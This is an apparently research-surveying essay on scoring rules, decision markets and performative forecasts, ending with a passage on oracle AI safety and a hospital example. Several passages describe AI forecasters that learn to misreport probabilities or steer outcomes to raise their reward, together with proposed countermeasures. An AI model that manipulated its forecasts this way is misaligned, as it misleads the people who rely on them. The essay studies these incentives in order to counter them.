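The honest forecast gets the worst score, although it leads to the best decision. Honestly reporting a confidence between 75% and about 85% scores lower than reporting one so low that the user solves the task himself. A completely flexible model could report certainty whenever *q* was above 75%, and the user would still make the right choices. A limited model can't always do this, and training may then push it to report low confidence where its advice would have been useful.

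This seems to have happened on one of the credit datasets. The linear model trained on the logarithmic score had a realised utility of 0.575, better than the 0.5 the user could earn alone. Training on the team formula produced a model that was always uncertain, and realised utility fell to exactly 0.5. Bansal and colleagues write that the more accurate model left the team worse off than the user alone, which is true under their formula, where it scored 0.487, but not in the payoffs the team would have received.

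They instead say that expected utility rewards calibrated beliefs, and attribute the gap to a general mismatch between training losses and the measures people care about. To check whether poor optimisation was to blame, they reduced each dataset to two features and searched exhaustively for the best linear model. The gap remained, which fits the algebra, since a more thorough search can't make an improper score proper. They also searched directly for the highest realised utility. On the real datasets, the resulting models beat those trained on the logarithmic score by at most 0.007, so there was little utility to gain on those datasets.

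### When calibrated confidence is hard to use

Exaggeration is one response to people who use honest forecasts poorly. In *Human-Aligned Calibration for AI-Assisted Decision Making*, Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez (2023) identified another difficulty, which arises even when forecasts are perfectly calibrated. Suppose the grower forms a hunch before hearing the forecast, and the four combinations of hunch and forecast are equally common. The table shows how often frost follows each combination.

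| Grower's hunch | Forecast of 30% | Forecast of 40% |
|---|---|---|
| Mild | 30% | 10% |
| Cold | 30% | 70% |

The forecasts are calibrated, because on average frost follows a 30% forecast on 30% of nights and a 40% forecast on 40% of nights. The grower's hunches are informative too, since frost is more common when he expects cold. But few people would think of the rule he should follow on nights when he expects mild weather, which is to protect the crop if the forecast is 30% and leave it alone if the forecast is 40%.

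Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez call a user rational if higher confidence, whether her own or the AI's, never makes her less willing to act. They prove that in infinitely many situations, no rational user's decision rule is optimal, even though the AI is perfectly calibrated and the user's own confidence is informative. In the example, the best rational rule costs the grower 20 a night, while the best rule overall costs 17.5. This definition of rationality is narrow, since someone who knew the table could follow the best rule. How much the theorem matters therefore depends on whether users are likely to find that rule for themselves.

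The proposed remedy is alignment between the user's confidence and the AI's. Alignment is perfect if the true probability of the event never falls when both confidences stay the same or rise. In that case, at least one natural rule is always optimal. If the true probability sometimes falls, but by no more than *α*, the best natural rule falls short of the optimum by at most *α* times a constant that depends on the payoffs.

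One way to achieve alignment is to calibrate the AI separately for each level of the user's confidence, which is a form of multicalibration. Where the forecaster used to say 40%, she would now say 10% on nights when the grower expects mild weather and 70% on nights when he expects cold. These forecasts are honest and more informative than the old ones, but she has to know what he expects before she gives them.

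Evidence that alignment helps people is so far modest. Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez reanalysed data on the four tasks, which ranged from paintings to incomes. The city photographs, which had the best alignment, were the only task where participants with the AI's advice outperformed the AI alone. The researchers advise caution, and four tasks that differ in many other ways can't show that alignment was the reason.

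*Human-alignment influences the utility of AI-assisted decision making* (2025) describes their follow-up experiment on 703 people. Participants saw 21 cards from a pile of 65, guessed the colour of a card drawn at random, and could revise the guess after seeing a perfectly calibrated AI's probability of red. The researchers varied the alignment by biasing which cards people saw. When the first guess was the less likely colour, people in the two better-aligned groups ended with the right choice at least 15 percentage points more often than those in the worst-aligned group. When the first guess was the likelier colour, the better-aligned groups did 1 or 2 points worse.

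Biasing the cards also changed what participants knew. In the worst-aligned group, the visible cards tended to match the AI's advice, so misled participants often got no warning from the cards. A cleaner comparison kept the cards the same and recalibrated the AI for each level of participants' confidence. This improved final choices by only about 2 points, and the evidence of improvement was weak for people whose first guess was wrong.

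Alignment may also make it easier to learn from experience. Corvelo Benz, Straitouri and Gomez-Rodriguez (2026), in *Learning to Decide with AI Assistance under Human-Alignment*, considered a user who sees the outcome after every decision, whichever action she took. If she has four levels of confidence and the AI has ten, she may have to learn the best action separately for each of the 40 combinations. With perfect alignment, she needs to learn only four thresholds, one for each level of her confidence. With *H* levels of human confidence, *B* levels of AI confidence and *T* decisions, total regret can grow at least as fast as √(*HBT*). Under perfect alignment, their algorithm keeps regret to the order of √(*HT* log *T*), which doesn't depend on *B*.

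They ran learning algorithms on data from the card game and the four earlier tasks. Algorithms that assumed alignment had lower regret than one that didn't, even though alignment was imperfect. The exception was the income task, where the true probability often failed to rise with the AI's confidence. The learners were simulated, so the result measures how hard the problem is, not how quickly people solve it.

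Alignment wouldn't correct the grower who moves halfway toward the forecast. He already responds in the right direction to both his own expectation and the forecast, but he acts only on forecasts above 35%. He needs to learn to act at a lower threshold, and a forecaster that exaggerates makes that harder.

### Measuring what an AI adds

If the user already has information of his own, the most accurate AI may not be the most useful. Guo, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Explaining and Improving Information Complementarities in Multi-Agent Decision-Making*, measure how much an AI could add to a person's decisions:

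complementary value = *R*(person's decisions and AI's forecasts) − *R*(person's decisions alone)

*R* is the average payoff of an ideal decision maker who sees the listed information and knows how it relates to the outcome. Complementary value resembles the marginal value that Amin and colleagues define, but what the person knows is inferred from her decisions. It gives only an upper limit on what a real user will gain. If records revealed the hunches of the grower in the last table, the forecasts would have a complementary value of 2.5 a night, although no natural rule would let him collect it.

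The measure doesn't fall when forecasts are distorted in a way the ideal decision maker can decode, such as 21% and 19% in place of 50% and 10%. A developer can therefore use the measure to choose between models, but needs something else, such as a proper scoring rule, to make the chosen model output undistorted probabilities.

Guo and colleagues tested the measure on 421 people who estimated house prices before and after seeing an AI's prediction. Two AI models were about equally accurate, with average errors of 14.3% and 14.5%. The first used two features that the researchers had disguised so participants couldn't interpret them, while the second used only features participants understood. By this measure, the model with the disguised features could cut people's errors by a further 4.6 percentage points, and the other model by 2.0.

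Overall, people's errors fell by 6.2 points with the first model and 6.0 with the second. The first model was clearly more helpful only when the display highlighted the features that supplied complementary information, where it reduced errors by 6.9 points compared with 5.3 for the second. Judging from the published averages, the second model helped slightly more in the other two conditions, by about 6.3 points compared with 5.9. People therefore needed help finding the extra information in the forecast to benefit from it.

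Studies of deepfakes, videos manipulated with software, support the same conclusion. Guo, Hartline and colleagues (2024) found in *Unexploited Information Value in Human-AI Collaboration* that people made poor use of a flickering face as a clue, while an AI used it well. Showing people the AI's prediction closed only part of the gap. In the later paper's analysis of the same task, the AI's predictions contained about 65% of the available information value and unaided human judgments about 15%. The judgments of people who had seen the AI's predictions contained about 30%, less than half of what copying the AI would have achieved.

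## Paying an adviser whose forecast chooses the action

A grower's sprinklers don't affect whether frost comes, so he can check every frost forecast against the weather. For many other decisions, he can't check every forecast. Suppose he can plant an empty field with either pears or plums. He asks an adviser how likely each crop is to succeed and plants the one with the better chance. If he plants pears, he never learns how plums would have done, so nobody can score her forecast for plums. Her forecasts therefore determine which one he can check.

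This gives her a reason to misreport, even if she has no stake of her own in what he plants and nothing she says affects how the trees grow.

### Why an accuracy score favours the predictable option

Suppose the adviser believes that pears have a 50% chance of success and plums a 25% chance. The grower pays her by the logarithmic score of her forecast for whichever crop he plants. If she reports both chances honestly, he plants pears, and her expected score is about −0.69. If she reports plums honestly but says that pears have only a 20% chance, he plants plums. Her expected score rises to about −0.56, but his chance of success is halved. *Joint Scoring Rules* (Hudson, 2024) takes these probabilities from a 2010 paper by Othman and Sandholm, which was apparently the first to point out the problem.

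The Brier score has the same flaw. If she reports her true belief *q*, her expected score is −*q*(1 − *q*), which is −0.25 with pears and −0.19 with plums. An outcome is easiest to predict when its probability is close to 0 or 1, so she expects a higher score if he plants the crop whose chance of success is further from 50%. This does no harm if one crop has a 90% chance of success and the other 40%, but it does when the better option is a gamble and the worse one will almost certainly fail.

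Othman and Sandholm proved that no scoring rule that treats success and failure alike can solve this problem if the decision maker always takes the option with the best forecast. A rule that favours success can. One version pays the adviser the negative of her Brier score, plus a bonus of 1 if the crop succeeds. Her expected payment for an honest forecast is then

*q* − *q*(1 − *q*) = *q*²

This is 0.25 for pears and 0.06 for plums, so she wants the grower to plant pears, and she still does best by stating the pears' chance accurately. But the rule gives her no reason to be accurate about plums. She could put their chance at 5% or 45%, and he would plant pears and pay her the same. Chen and Kash (2011), in *Information Elicitation for Decision Making*, credit Othman and Sandholm with an equivalent rule.

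### Decision markets

The problem is harder to solve with several advisers. In a common prediction market design, traders take turns revising a public forecast, and each receives the score of her own forecast minus the score of the previous one. A trader therefore makes money only by improving the forecast. In 1999 the economist Robin Hanson proposed what he called a decision market, in which a decision maker runs one of these prediction markets for each available action, takes the action with the best final forecast, and cancels the other markets.

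Chen, Kash and colleagues (2014), in *Eliciting Predictions and Recommendations for Decision Making*, show how a trader can profit from a false forecast when the forecasts determine the decision. A company is choosing between solar and wind power. The markets put the chance of a profit at 2/3 for solar and 2/5 for wind. The last trader agrees about wind but believes that the chance for solar is only 1/3. If she corrects only the solar forecast, the company invests in wind and cancels the solar market, and she earns nothing. If she also claims that wind has no chance, the company invests in solar, which she believes is the worse investment, and she collects a reward for correcting the solar forecast, an expected 2/9 on their version of the Brier score.

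Adding a bonus for success doesn't solve this. The trader's payment also depends on the score of the previous forecast, and her report affects which of the previous forecasts counts. Chen and Kash describe a market where the current forecasts give the first option an 80% chance of success and the second 30%. A trader believes the true chances are 80% and 75%. If she reports this, the decision maker takes the first option, whose forecast she has not improved. If she raises the second forecast to 81% instead, he takes the second option. She expects to gain about 0.20, because 81% is much closer to 75% than 30% was. A later trader with the same beliefs would earn nothing by lowering 81% to 75%, since the decision maker would then return to the first option. The market can therefore settle on the worse option even when every remaining trader knows that the other is better.

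Chen and Kash point out that traders have no reason to manipulate the forecasts if they expect others to correct them before the market closes. The risk of manipulation comes from those who trade late.

Simulated traders can learn this kind of manipulation without being told to. *Decision Market Based Learning For Multi-agent Contextual Bandit Problems* (2022) reports simulations in which a single learning agent advised a decision maker who always took the option with the best forecast. In most of the simulations, the agent's reports resembled those it made when the decision maker sometimes chose at random. But agents also learned to understate the chances when they received one particular signal, much as Othman and Sandholm had expected. *Carroll Mechanisms* (2026), a research agenda, still describes using decision markets for real decisions as a hard problem.

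### Choosing at random to keep every forecast honest

A decision maker can make traders honest about every option if he is willing to take each of them some of the time. Chen, Kash and colleagues, in *Decision Markets With Good Incentives*, divide the score for the chosen action by the probability of choosing it. If the grower plants the recommended crop with probability 0.9 and the other with probability 0.1, he multiplies the score by about 1.1 when he plants the first and by 10 when he plants the second. The probabilities cancel in the average:

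expected score = 0.9 × (score for pears ÷ 0.9) + 0.1 × (score for plums ÷ 0.1) = score for pears + score for plums

The adviser expects the same total as if the farmer had planted both crops and scored both forecasts. With the Brier score and her original beliefs, she expects −0.44 if she is honest and −0.53 if she says 20% for pears. Saying 20% changes which crop he will probably plant, but that no longer affects what she expects to earn.

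Chen and colleagues compare the decision maker to a teaching assistant who has time to mark only one question on each exam paper. Students will neglect any question he is unlikely to mark. To prevent this, he has to give every question some chance of being marked, and give proportionately more weight to the ones he is less likely to mark.

They also prove that a decision market can't be strictly proper without this randomness. Suppose that, after some set of final forecasts, the grower would never plant plums. Two traders who agree about pears but disagree about plums would then expect the same payment from any given report, so the same report would be best for both, although it can match the beliefs of only one. The later paper finds exceptions for a single adviser, but they are too rare to be useful.

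Randomising means the grower sometimes has to plant the worse crop. If he does so one time in ten, his chance of success falls from 50% to 47.5%. He can reduce this loss by choosing plums only one time in a thousand, but he then has to multiply the score for the plum forecast by 1,000. If the adviser gave plums a 25% chance and they succeed, her penalty is about 560, while an ordinary Brier penalty is never more than 1. Chen and colleagues show that a market organiser's maximum possible loss grows without limit as the probability of any action approaches zero. Wang (2020), in *Implementing Securities Based Decision Markets with Stochastic Decision Rules*, describes an insurance scheme that passes this risk to a third party, who would still need to be able to pay.

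The adviser also has to believe that the decision maker might really take a bad action. A person who has just learned that an option is terrible may refuse to take it, even after promising to. Hudson adds that people may not know the exact probabilities with which they choose, and that training a model this way takes more and more data as the probabilities shrink. Randomising therefore suits frequent, low-stakes decisions, such as which of two web pages to show a visitor, much better than decisions like whether to plant an orchard.

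Choosing at random also isn't enough without the right payments. Chen and Kash describe a rule that chooses between two options in proportion to their forecast chances of success, and a score that makes a single adviser strictly honest under that rule. The same rule and score fail in a market. If the forecasts are 80% and 70%, and a trader believes that both are correct, she does best by changing both to 75%. The forecasts then no longer show which option is better, and the next trader with the same beliefs will leave them that way. Dividing the payments by the choice probabilities avoids this, but only for traders who consider one forecast at a time. Someone who trades more than once may still mislead the others early on to profit from correcting them later.

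### Shares in the result

The grower may prefer to follow his adviser's recommendation every time and ask what she will then report honestly. When the only outcomes are success and failure, with the bonus rule he gets an honest recommendation and an honest probability that the recommended crop will succeed. But suppose he cares about the size of his profit. Pears would earn him 0, 5, 10, 15 or 20, each equally likely, for an average of 10. Plums would earn him exactly 6. He would like the adviser to recommend pears and tell him how widely the profit could vary.

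According to Oesterheld and Conitzer's *Decision Scoring Rules*, if a payment is to make the adviser's recommendation honest whatever she believes, it can strictly reward her for reporting only the expected utility of the recommended action, meaning how good the outcome will be for the decision maker on average. It can't strictly reward an honest report of the variance, or of the chance of earning nothing.

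A Brier payment can reward an adviser for recommending a bad action. It scores her forecast by 2*p* − Σ*p*ᵢ², where *p* is the probability she gave to the actual outcome and the sum runs over all the outcomes, so a perfect forecast scores 1. In Oesterheld and Conitzer's example, the best action leads to *m* equally likely outcomes and another action leads to a bad outcome for certain. An honest forecast has an expected score of 1/*m* for the best action and 1 for the bad one, so the adviser recommends the bad one. For the grower's field, the expected scores are 0.2 for pears and 1 for plums.

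To see why the theorem holds, suppose that two crops have the same average profit, but an honest adviser expects to earn more for recommending the first. If the second crop became very slightly more profitable, she would still prefer to recommend the first, which would now be the wrong advice. Her expected pay for honest advice must therefore be the same for all crops with the same average profit, however widely their profits vary. A strictly proper score can't meet this requirement, because it has to pay more on average when the outcome is certain than when it is a gamble between outcomes.

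With payments that meet the requirement, the grower in effect gives or sells the adviser shares in the result. Each share pays her one unit for every unit of his utility, so once she owns some she wants him to choose well. If the price rises with each share she buys, she will keep buying until the next share costs as much as she expects it to pay. The number she buys then shows how much profit she expects.

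Chen and Kash give a formula that can serve as an example. If the adviser reports an expected profit of *U* and the actual profit is *u*, she receives

2*Uu* − *U*²

She has in effect bought 2*U* shares for a total of *U*². The price of the next share is half the number she already owns, so it reaches *U* when she stops. If the true average profit is *μ*, her expected payment is *μ*² − (*U* − *μ*)². She does best by reporting *U* = *μ* and, as long as average profits are positive, recommending the crop with the highest *μ*. The bonus rule for success and failure uses the same formula, with a profit of 1 for success and 0 for failure.

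The table compares this payment with the Brier payment. The grower can scale either one down to an amount he can afford.

| Adviser's recommendation and forecast | Expected Brier payment | Expected payment from shares |
|---|---|---|
| Pears; 0, 5, 10, 15 or 20 (honest) | 0.2 | 100 |
| Pears; exactly 10 | −0.6 | 100 |
| Pears; 2, 7, 12, 17 or 22 | −0.2 | 96 |
| Plums; exactly 6 (honest) | 1 | 36 |

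The shares lead her to recommend pears and to state their average profit correctly. But she earns as much for forecasting a profit of exactly 10 as for describing the real spread. If the grower has borrowed money to plant the field, the one-in-five chance of earning nothing may matter a lot to him, and she has no financial reason to estimate that chance correctly or even to look into it.

The restriction applies only to outcomes that his choice affects. If he will see the result of a soil test before he plants, he can also pay her for an accurate forecast of that result, because her recommendation doesn't affect it.

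The shares also have to be shares of the grower's utility, which may differ from his cash profit. If a total loss would ruin him, a share of the cash profit would make the adviser too willing to recommend a gamble. Similarly, Oesterheld and Conitzer point out in *Minimum-Regret Contracts for Principal-Expert Problems* that a payment growing exponentially with utility would sometimes lead an expert to prefer a risky action to a safe one with higher average utility.

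### What paying for results does to research

A grower who sells his adviser shares at rising prices learns more than one who gives her a fixed fraction of the result, because he can infer the profit she expects from the number of shares she buys. But rising prices also reward her for learning things that don't affect his decision. Suppose a study could reveal whether pears will earn 7 or 13 on average, with each equally likely. Either figure is better than the 6 from plums, so he should plant pears whatever the study finds. With rising prices, the study still raises her expected payment from 100 to 109, the average of 7² and 13², whereas with a fixed fraction it leaves her expected payment unchanged.

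Oesterheld and Conitzer report that payments proportional to the result are the only ones that reward an honest recommendation without ever making the adviser prefer irrelevant information to relevant information. They also acknowledge that such payments do not reward accuracy in a forecast beyond the choice of a good action. The more closely the grower ties the adviser's pay to results alone, the more reason she has to study what matters to the decision, and the less reason she has to describe the consequences accurately. The theorem does not imply that she will describe them badly, since she loses nothing by being honest once she knows the facts. The lack of a reward for accuracy matters most when the details take work to discover, or when some other pressure leads her to misstate them.

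The size of the fraction matters when research costs the adviser money. Suppose good advice would add 8 to the grower's expected profit, and he gives her half of what he earns beyond what he could have expected without her. She expects 4 from doing the research, so she does it if it costs her less than 4. If it costs almost nothing, he has paid about 4 more than he needed to. If it costs slightly more than 4, she doesn't do it, and he misses a net gain of nearly 4. This loss, called his regret, is never more than half the value of the advice. Oesterheld and Conitzer prove that no other payment guarantees a lower limit on regret if he knows nothing about what she could learn or what it would cost. With *n* advisers, the best guarantee comes from giving each of them 1/(*n* + 1) of the gain. With four advisers he would keep a fifth of it, and his regret could reach 80% of the value of the advice.

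The adviser must also share the losses. If the field earns less than he could have expected without her, she owes him money, which she may be unable or unwilling to pay.

When there are several advisers, none of them can be allowed to profit if the project fails, so a market that pays for results can't let traders bet against the project. It also can't pay them according to how much their reports change the decision maker's mind, as prediction markets do. An adviser whose information turns out to be useless still expects a positive payment. Oesterheld and Conitzer see only one way to avoid this, which is to set each adviser's pay in advance according to the value of the information she is likely to have.

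### Forecasters in competition

Hudson objects that paying for results requires the decision maker to put a number on how good each outcome is, which is often difficult. This method can also fail if the outcome changes what he values or his ability to report it honestly. Hudson's alternative, designed with powerful AI forecasters in mind, pays only for accuracy but makes two or more forecasters compete. Each gives a forecast for every action. The decision maker believes the most favourable forecast for each action and takes the action that then looks best. Each forecaster receives her own accuracy score minus the average score of the others, so the payments add up to zero, apart from any fixed fee.

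Return to pears with a 50% chance of success and plums with a 25% chance, and suppose that two forecasters, Ana and Ben, both know this. Under the Brier score, their possible reports lead to these results:

| Reports | Crop planted | Ana's expected payment | Ben's expected payment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both honest | Pears | 0 | 0 |
| Ana says 20% for pears | Pears | −0.09 | 0.09 |
| Both say 20% for pears | Plums | 0 | 0 |
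| Ana says 60% for plums | Plums | −0.12 | 0.12 |

Plums are still easier to predict than pears, but this no longer helps Ana, because Ben's score would improve by the same amount. If only Ana gives a falsely low forecast for pears, the grower believes Ben and she loses. If they both do it, either could gain 0.09 by forecasting honestly instead, so the arrangement is unstable.

Hudson proves that in every equilibrium, where no forecaster could gain by changing only their own report, the decision maker takes the action he most prefers and all the forecasts for that action are honest. Unlike shares, this gives him forecasts of the full range of possible outcomes. The forecasts for other actions may be wrong, but only by a limited amount, because a rival could exploit a large enough error by getting the decision maker to take that action. Hudson also proves that, among scoring rules that treat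 all outcomes and forecasters alike, only zero-sum ones can achieve this.

Further results make the scheme easier to use. With two forecasters, a decision maker who maximises expected utility can average their forecasts instead of believing the more favourable one. He can search a long list of actions by repeatedly comparing one half with the other, which takes about ten comparisons for 1,000 actions. If he wants honest forecasts for some of the actions he probably won't take, he can randomise among only those he finds acceptable. Under the scheme of Chen and colleagues, he would also have to risk taking the terrible ones.

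Hudson tested the idea on small neural networks in an artificial environment with eight actions and eight outcomes. To reward manipulation, Hudson let the training gradient run through each forecast's effect on the decision. Without competition, accuracy across all the actions rose at first and then fell sharply, and the decision maker's utility stopped improving. With competition under zero-sum scoring, both kept rising. A second experiment used a model that had already learned to manipulate. Competition between two slightly different versions of its forecasts removed the behaviour faster than removing the incentive did. The method can therefore work in training, although the environment was far simpler than any real decision.

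The proofs assume that all the forecasters know the true probabilities, and the scheme can fail if they don't. Suppose Ana knows that the chances are 50% for pears and 25% for plums, but Ben believes and reports 40% and 45%. If Ana is honest, the grower plants pears and she expects to beat Ben by 0.01. If she lowers her forecast for pears to 40%, the grower follows Ben's forecast and plants plums, where Ben's error is larger, and she expects to beat him by 0.04. The trader in the decision market did the same thing when she steered the company towards the option she could correct. Hudson leaves the case of forecasters with different information to future work. This gap seems serious for human experts, since people usually consult several of them because they know different things, and smaller for two copies of the same model.

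A simpler arrangement is possible with two advisers, one to recommend and one to predict. In an example from Oesterheld and Conitzer, the first adviser chooses the action and receives a share of the result, while the second forecasts the outcome of that action and receives a Brier score. The grower gets a good recommendation from one and accurate detail from the other, and the advisers don't need to have the same information. But he has to follow the recommendation whatever the second adviser tells him. If a forecast of heavy losses could change his mind, the second adviser would again have a reason to understate the prospects of the crop that is harder to predict.

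## Forecasts that change the outcome they predict

An adviser who steers the grower towards plums changes what he plants, but nothing she says makes either crop more likely to succeed. A performative forecast does change the probability of the outcome it predicts. Oesterheld and colleagues give the example of a newspaper whose AI forecasts whether a bank will suffer a run, with many depositors withdrawing their money at once. Readers use the forecast to decide whether to withdraw theirs. If the newspaper prints a probability of *p*, the chance of a run becomes

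*f*(*p*) = *p* − 1.5(*p* − 0.1)(*p* − 0.6)(*p* − 0.9)

Three forecasts, 10%, 60% and 90%, are still true after people have read them. Each is a fixed point, meaning that it equals the probability of the event once the forecast is public. Oesterheld and colleagues use fixed points as their standard of honesty, because readers can rely on such a forecast when they make decisions. Heitzig (2026), in *Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles via Lattice Theory*, traces the idea to the economists Grunberg, Modigliani and Simon, who proved in 1954 that a correct public prediction can exist. They were answering earlier claims that nobody could predict social events in public. For a yes-or-no event, a fixed point always exists if the public's reaction changes gradually with the forecast.

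The table shows a forecaster's expected reward for different forecasts. The accuracy reward is the negative of the Brier score. The decision reward assumes that a run costs the readers 100 in total and that they pass this loss on to the forecaster.

| Forecast of a run | Chance of a run once published | Accuracy reward | Decision reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 8.1% | −0.081 | −8.1 |
| 10% (fixed point) | 10% | −0.090 | −10 |
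| 60% (fixed point) | 60% | −0.240 | −60 |
| 90% (fixed point) | 90% | −0.090 | −90 |
| 100% | 94.6% | −0.054 | −94.6 |

The accuracy reward is highest for announcing that a run is certain. As with the pears and plums, an honest forecaster expects a higher Brier reward when the outcome is easier to predict, and here her forecast can make it easier by pushing the probability of a run towards 0 or 1. The accuracy reward is also the same for an honest 10% as for an honest 90%, although the bank is fairly safe at 10% and close to ruin at 90%.

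The decision reward is highest for a forecast close to zero, which makes a bank run least likely but understates the risk by about 8 percentage points. This reward favours whatever outcome the person giving it prefers, so a speculator who had bet on the bank's collapse would reward the forecaster for saying 100%.

### How far the best report is from the truth

The forecaster has a reason to misreport even when there is only one fixed point. Suppose that a forecast of a 70% chance of a petrol shortage would be correct, and that every 10 points added to the forecast add 2 points to the chance, because more drivers fill their tanks. This is a case of a model by Chan (2022), in *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction*. If *q* is the fixed point and *α* is the strength of the forecast's influence, here 0.2, the report with the best expected Brier score is

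*q* + *α*(2*q* − 1)/(2 − 4*α*)

as long as *α* is below one half and the result lies between 0 and 1. The forecaster should say 76.7%, which raises the true chance to 71.3%. With an influence of 0.4, she should say 100%, although the true chance would then be only 82%. When the fixed point is below 50%, she understates the chance instead.

A small misreport raises the forecaster's expected score because the penalty grows with the square of the error, while the gain from shifting the outcome grows in proportion to the shift. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that for every strictly proper score there are such situations with a single fixed point that is not the best report. Except for reports of complete certainty, the best report is almost never a fixed point if the public's reactions vary smoothly and at random.

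They also prove a limit on the error:

‖*p* − *f*(*p*)‖ ≤ ‖*Df*(*p*)‖ × ‖*g*(*p*)‖ / *γ*

The left side is the distance between the best report and the probabilities it brings about. On the right, *Df* measures how strongly those probabilities respond to the forecast. The other two quantities describe the curve of an honest forecaster's expected reward plotted against her belief. Its slope, *g*, is what she gains by making an outcome slightly more likely, and its bend, *γ*, is how severely she is penalized for a small misreport. For a yes-or-no event and the Brier score, the error is at most the influence multiplied by the report's distance from 50%. An influence of 0.01 therefore limits the error to half a percentage point.

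Stronger influence produces substantial errors. Oesterheld and colleagues simulated events with five possible outcomes and 948 randomly generated public reactions, and found the report with the best Brier score for each. The distance between the reported and the true probabilities averaged 0.10 and exceeded 0.138 in a quarter of cases. They conclude that errors above 5 to 10% are common in this setting. But in these simulations the probabilities could move, on average, by more than half as much as the forecast did, and few real forecasts could have that much influence.

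### Scores and training methods that reduce the error

For yes-or-no events, the designer can choose a score that makes the error as small as they like. The error depends on the slope of the reward curve divided by its bend, so Oesterheld and colleagues use a curve that steepens exponentially. If its slope at *p* is e^(*Kp*), the error is at most the influence divided by *K*. Keeping the petrol forecast within one percentage point of the truth requires a *K* of 20.

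The drawback is that the score barely rewards accuracy over much of its range. The weight on each decision threshold depends on how sharply the curve bends there, so with *K* at 20, decisions at 90% get about nine million times the weight of those at 10%. A forecaster would have almost no reason to find out whether a risk was 10% or 15%. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that every score with such a guarantee has this kind of imbalance. The forecaster can also still prefer one fixed point to another. She would choose the 90% forecast of a bank run with this curve and the 10% forecast with its mirror image.

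With three or more outcomes, no proper score can make the error arbitrarily small. The forecaster can misstate the probabilities in a direction that hardly changes her expected score, and the public's reaction may then shift the true probabilities in a direction that raises that score. However, when the influence is weak, the proof's lower bound on the error is only about 0.013 times the influence, so some scores may do much better than the Brier score.

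Chan suggests paying forecasters a fixed fee and penalizing them if an audit finds a misreport. Honest reporting is then their best option, because they gain nothing by shifting the outcome. But the auditor needs some idea of what the honest forecast would have been, and Chan doesn't know how to penalize an algorithm in this way.

Developers can instead change how they train the model. They publish a forecast, observe how often the event follows, fit the next forecast to that frequency, and repeat. Each step treats the observed frequency as given, so the model gets no reward for changing it. In the bank example, a first forecast of 50% leads to a run 47.6% of the time, and later forecasts fall towards 10%. A first forecast of 70% leads to a run 71.8% of the time, and later forecasts climb towards 90%. The final forecast is accurate in both cases, but the first forecast determines whether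 the bank is likely to survive.

### AI systems that only answer questions

These results bear on a long-standing proposal to make powerful AI safer by building an oracle, a system that answers questions but doesn't act on its own. Proponents hope that a system that only reports what it believes won't try to reshape the world. *Underspecification of Oracle AI* objects that rewarding an oracle for accuracy gives it an incentive to make the world more predictable through its answers. For example, a highly trusted oracle could move share prices by forecasting them.

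How far this could go depends on the oracle's abilities. *Predicting perverse donors* argues that a predictive AI could act indirectly, by making forecasts that lead people to do things they would never otherwise have considered. Whether it would do so depends on whether it could find such strange outcomes and how self-confirming they are compared with ordinary ones. Demski's *The Parable of Predict-O-Matic* explores this problem through a story about a prediction machine, and connects it with the worry that a trained system may contain an optimiser with aims of its own. Even without such aims, the repeated training described above reaches a self-fulfilling forecast, although no step in it searches for one.

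Armstrong and O'Rorke proposed a way to remove the incentive to influence readers. Their oracle forecasts what will happen if nobody reads its answer. The developers withhold the answer on some randomly chosen occasions and score the oracle only on those. It can't improve its score by influencing readers, because nobody reads the answers that are scored.

Heitzig objects that this forecast assumes nobody will read it, which is false once someone does. That is a serious problem for a depositor, who needs to know what other readers will do. It matters less to a health official deciding whether to issue a warning, because one thing she needs to know is the risk without a warning.

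Scientist AI, a current research programme associated with the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, proposes a system built around a predictor with no goals of its own. *AI Safety* (2026) gives the example of an AI agent that is about to install a software patch. The predictor estimates the likely consequences, and a separate layer compares them with safety thresholds before allowing the installation. The predictor's training is meant to be "consequence-invariant", so that the effects of its forecasts after deployment never influence how developers train or select it. According to *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (2026), this rules out rewarding the predictor for results people like. It also rules out choosing between saved versions of the model by their error after deployment, which would be the harmful kind of accuracy reward. The paper also discusses whether training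 could pass through dangerous, imperfect predictors on the way to an honest one.

Consequence-invariant training doesn't determine which fixed point to report. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* allows the system to choose the safer one where appropriate. In Heitzig's view, any such choice is a form of agency that a capable system could learn to exploit, and the programme currently relies on audited human judgment for this step. Heitzig proposes that the oracle report a set of probabilities instead. If a reader adopts and acts on any part of the set, the resulting probability must also be in the set, and every probability in the set must arise in this way. The oracle reports the smallest set that qualifies, so it has no choice to make.

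For simple questions, Heitzig restricts the answer to a range. If readers respond in an orderly way, the range runs from the probability with no forecast to the fixed point that repeated updating would reach. If the chance of a bank run would be 30% without a forecast and the fixed point is 10%, the oracle would answer "10% to 30%". This avoids having to choose one probability, but a depositor who should withdraw when the risk is above 20% would still not know whether to withdraw. Heitzig also notes that sets are difficult to elicit with proper scoring rules.

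The argument for a decision reward is that a widely read forecast will influence events anyway. If any of several forecasts would come true once published, the forecaster may as well choose the one that does people the most good, and an accuracy reward gives it no reason to. Oesterheld and colleagues partly agree. They write that an oracle ideally would not think about influencing the world at all, but that if it does, it should choose good fixed points (forecasts that come true once published) over bad ones.

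The argument against a decision reward is that it rewards influence itself. An oracle rewarded for preventing bank runs does best by saying whatever calms depositors, even when the bank is unsound and they would be better off knowing. Any gap between the reward and what people want matters more as the oracle becomes more capable. An accuracy reward creates a problem only where the forecast affects the outcome used to score it, and developers can try to break that link. Breaking it under a decision reward would defeat the reward's purpose. It therefore seems safer to train a capable oracle for accuracy on outcomes it could not have influenced, and to have people openly make any choice between fixed points.

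### When accurate forecasts harm patients

Forecasts can cause the outcomes that confirm them even when no forecaster is trying to earn a reward. In *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies*, van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues (2025) describe a hypothetical hospital that gives radiotherapy to all its patients with end-stage cancer. The treatment has side effects, so the hospital decides to reserve it for those likely to live longest. Its researchers build a model that forecasts six-month survival from how fast the tumour is growing. Patients with fast-growing tumours have worse forecasts, so they no longer receive radiotherapy, even though their tumours respond to it better than slow-growing ones do.

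Suppose there are 100 patients with slow-growing tumours and 100 with fast-growing ones, and that radiotherapy does nothing for slow-growing tumours. When everyone received radiotherapy, 60 patients with slow-growing tumours and 40 with fast-growing ones survived, so the model forecasts survival rates of 60% and 40%. Once the hospital acts on these forecasts, 60 patients with slow-growing tumours still survive, but only 20 with fast-growing ones do.

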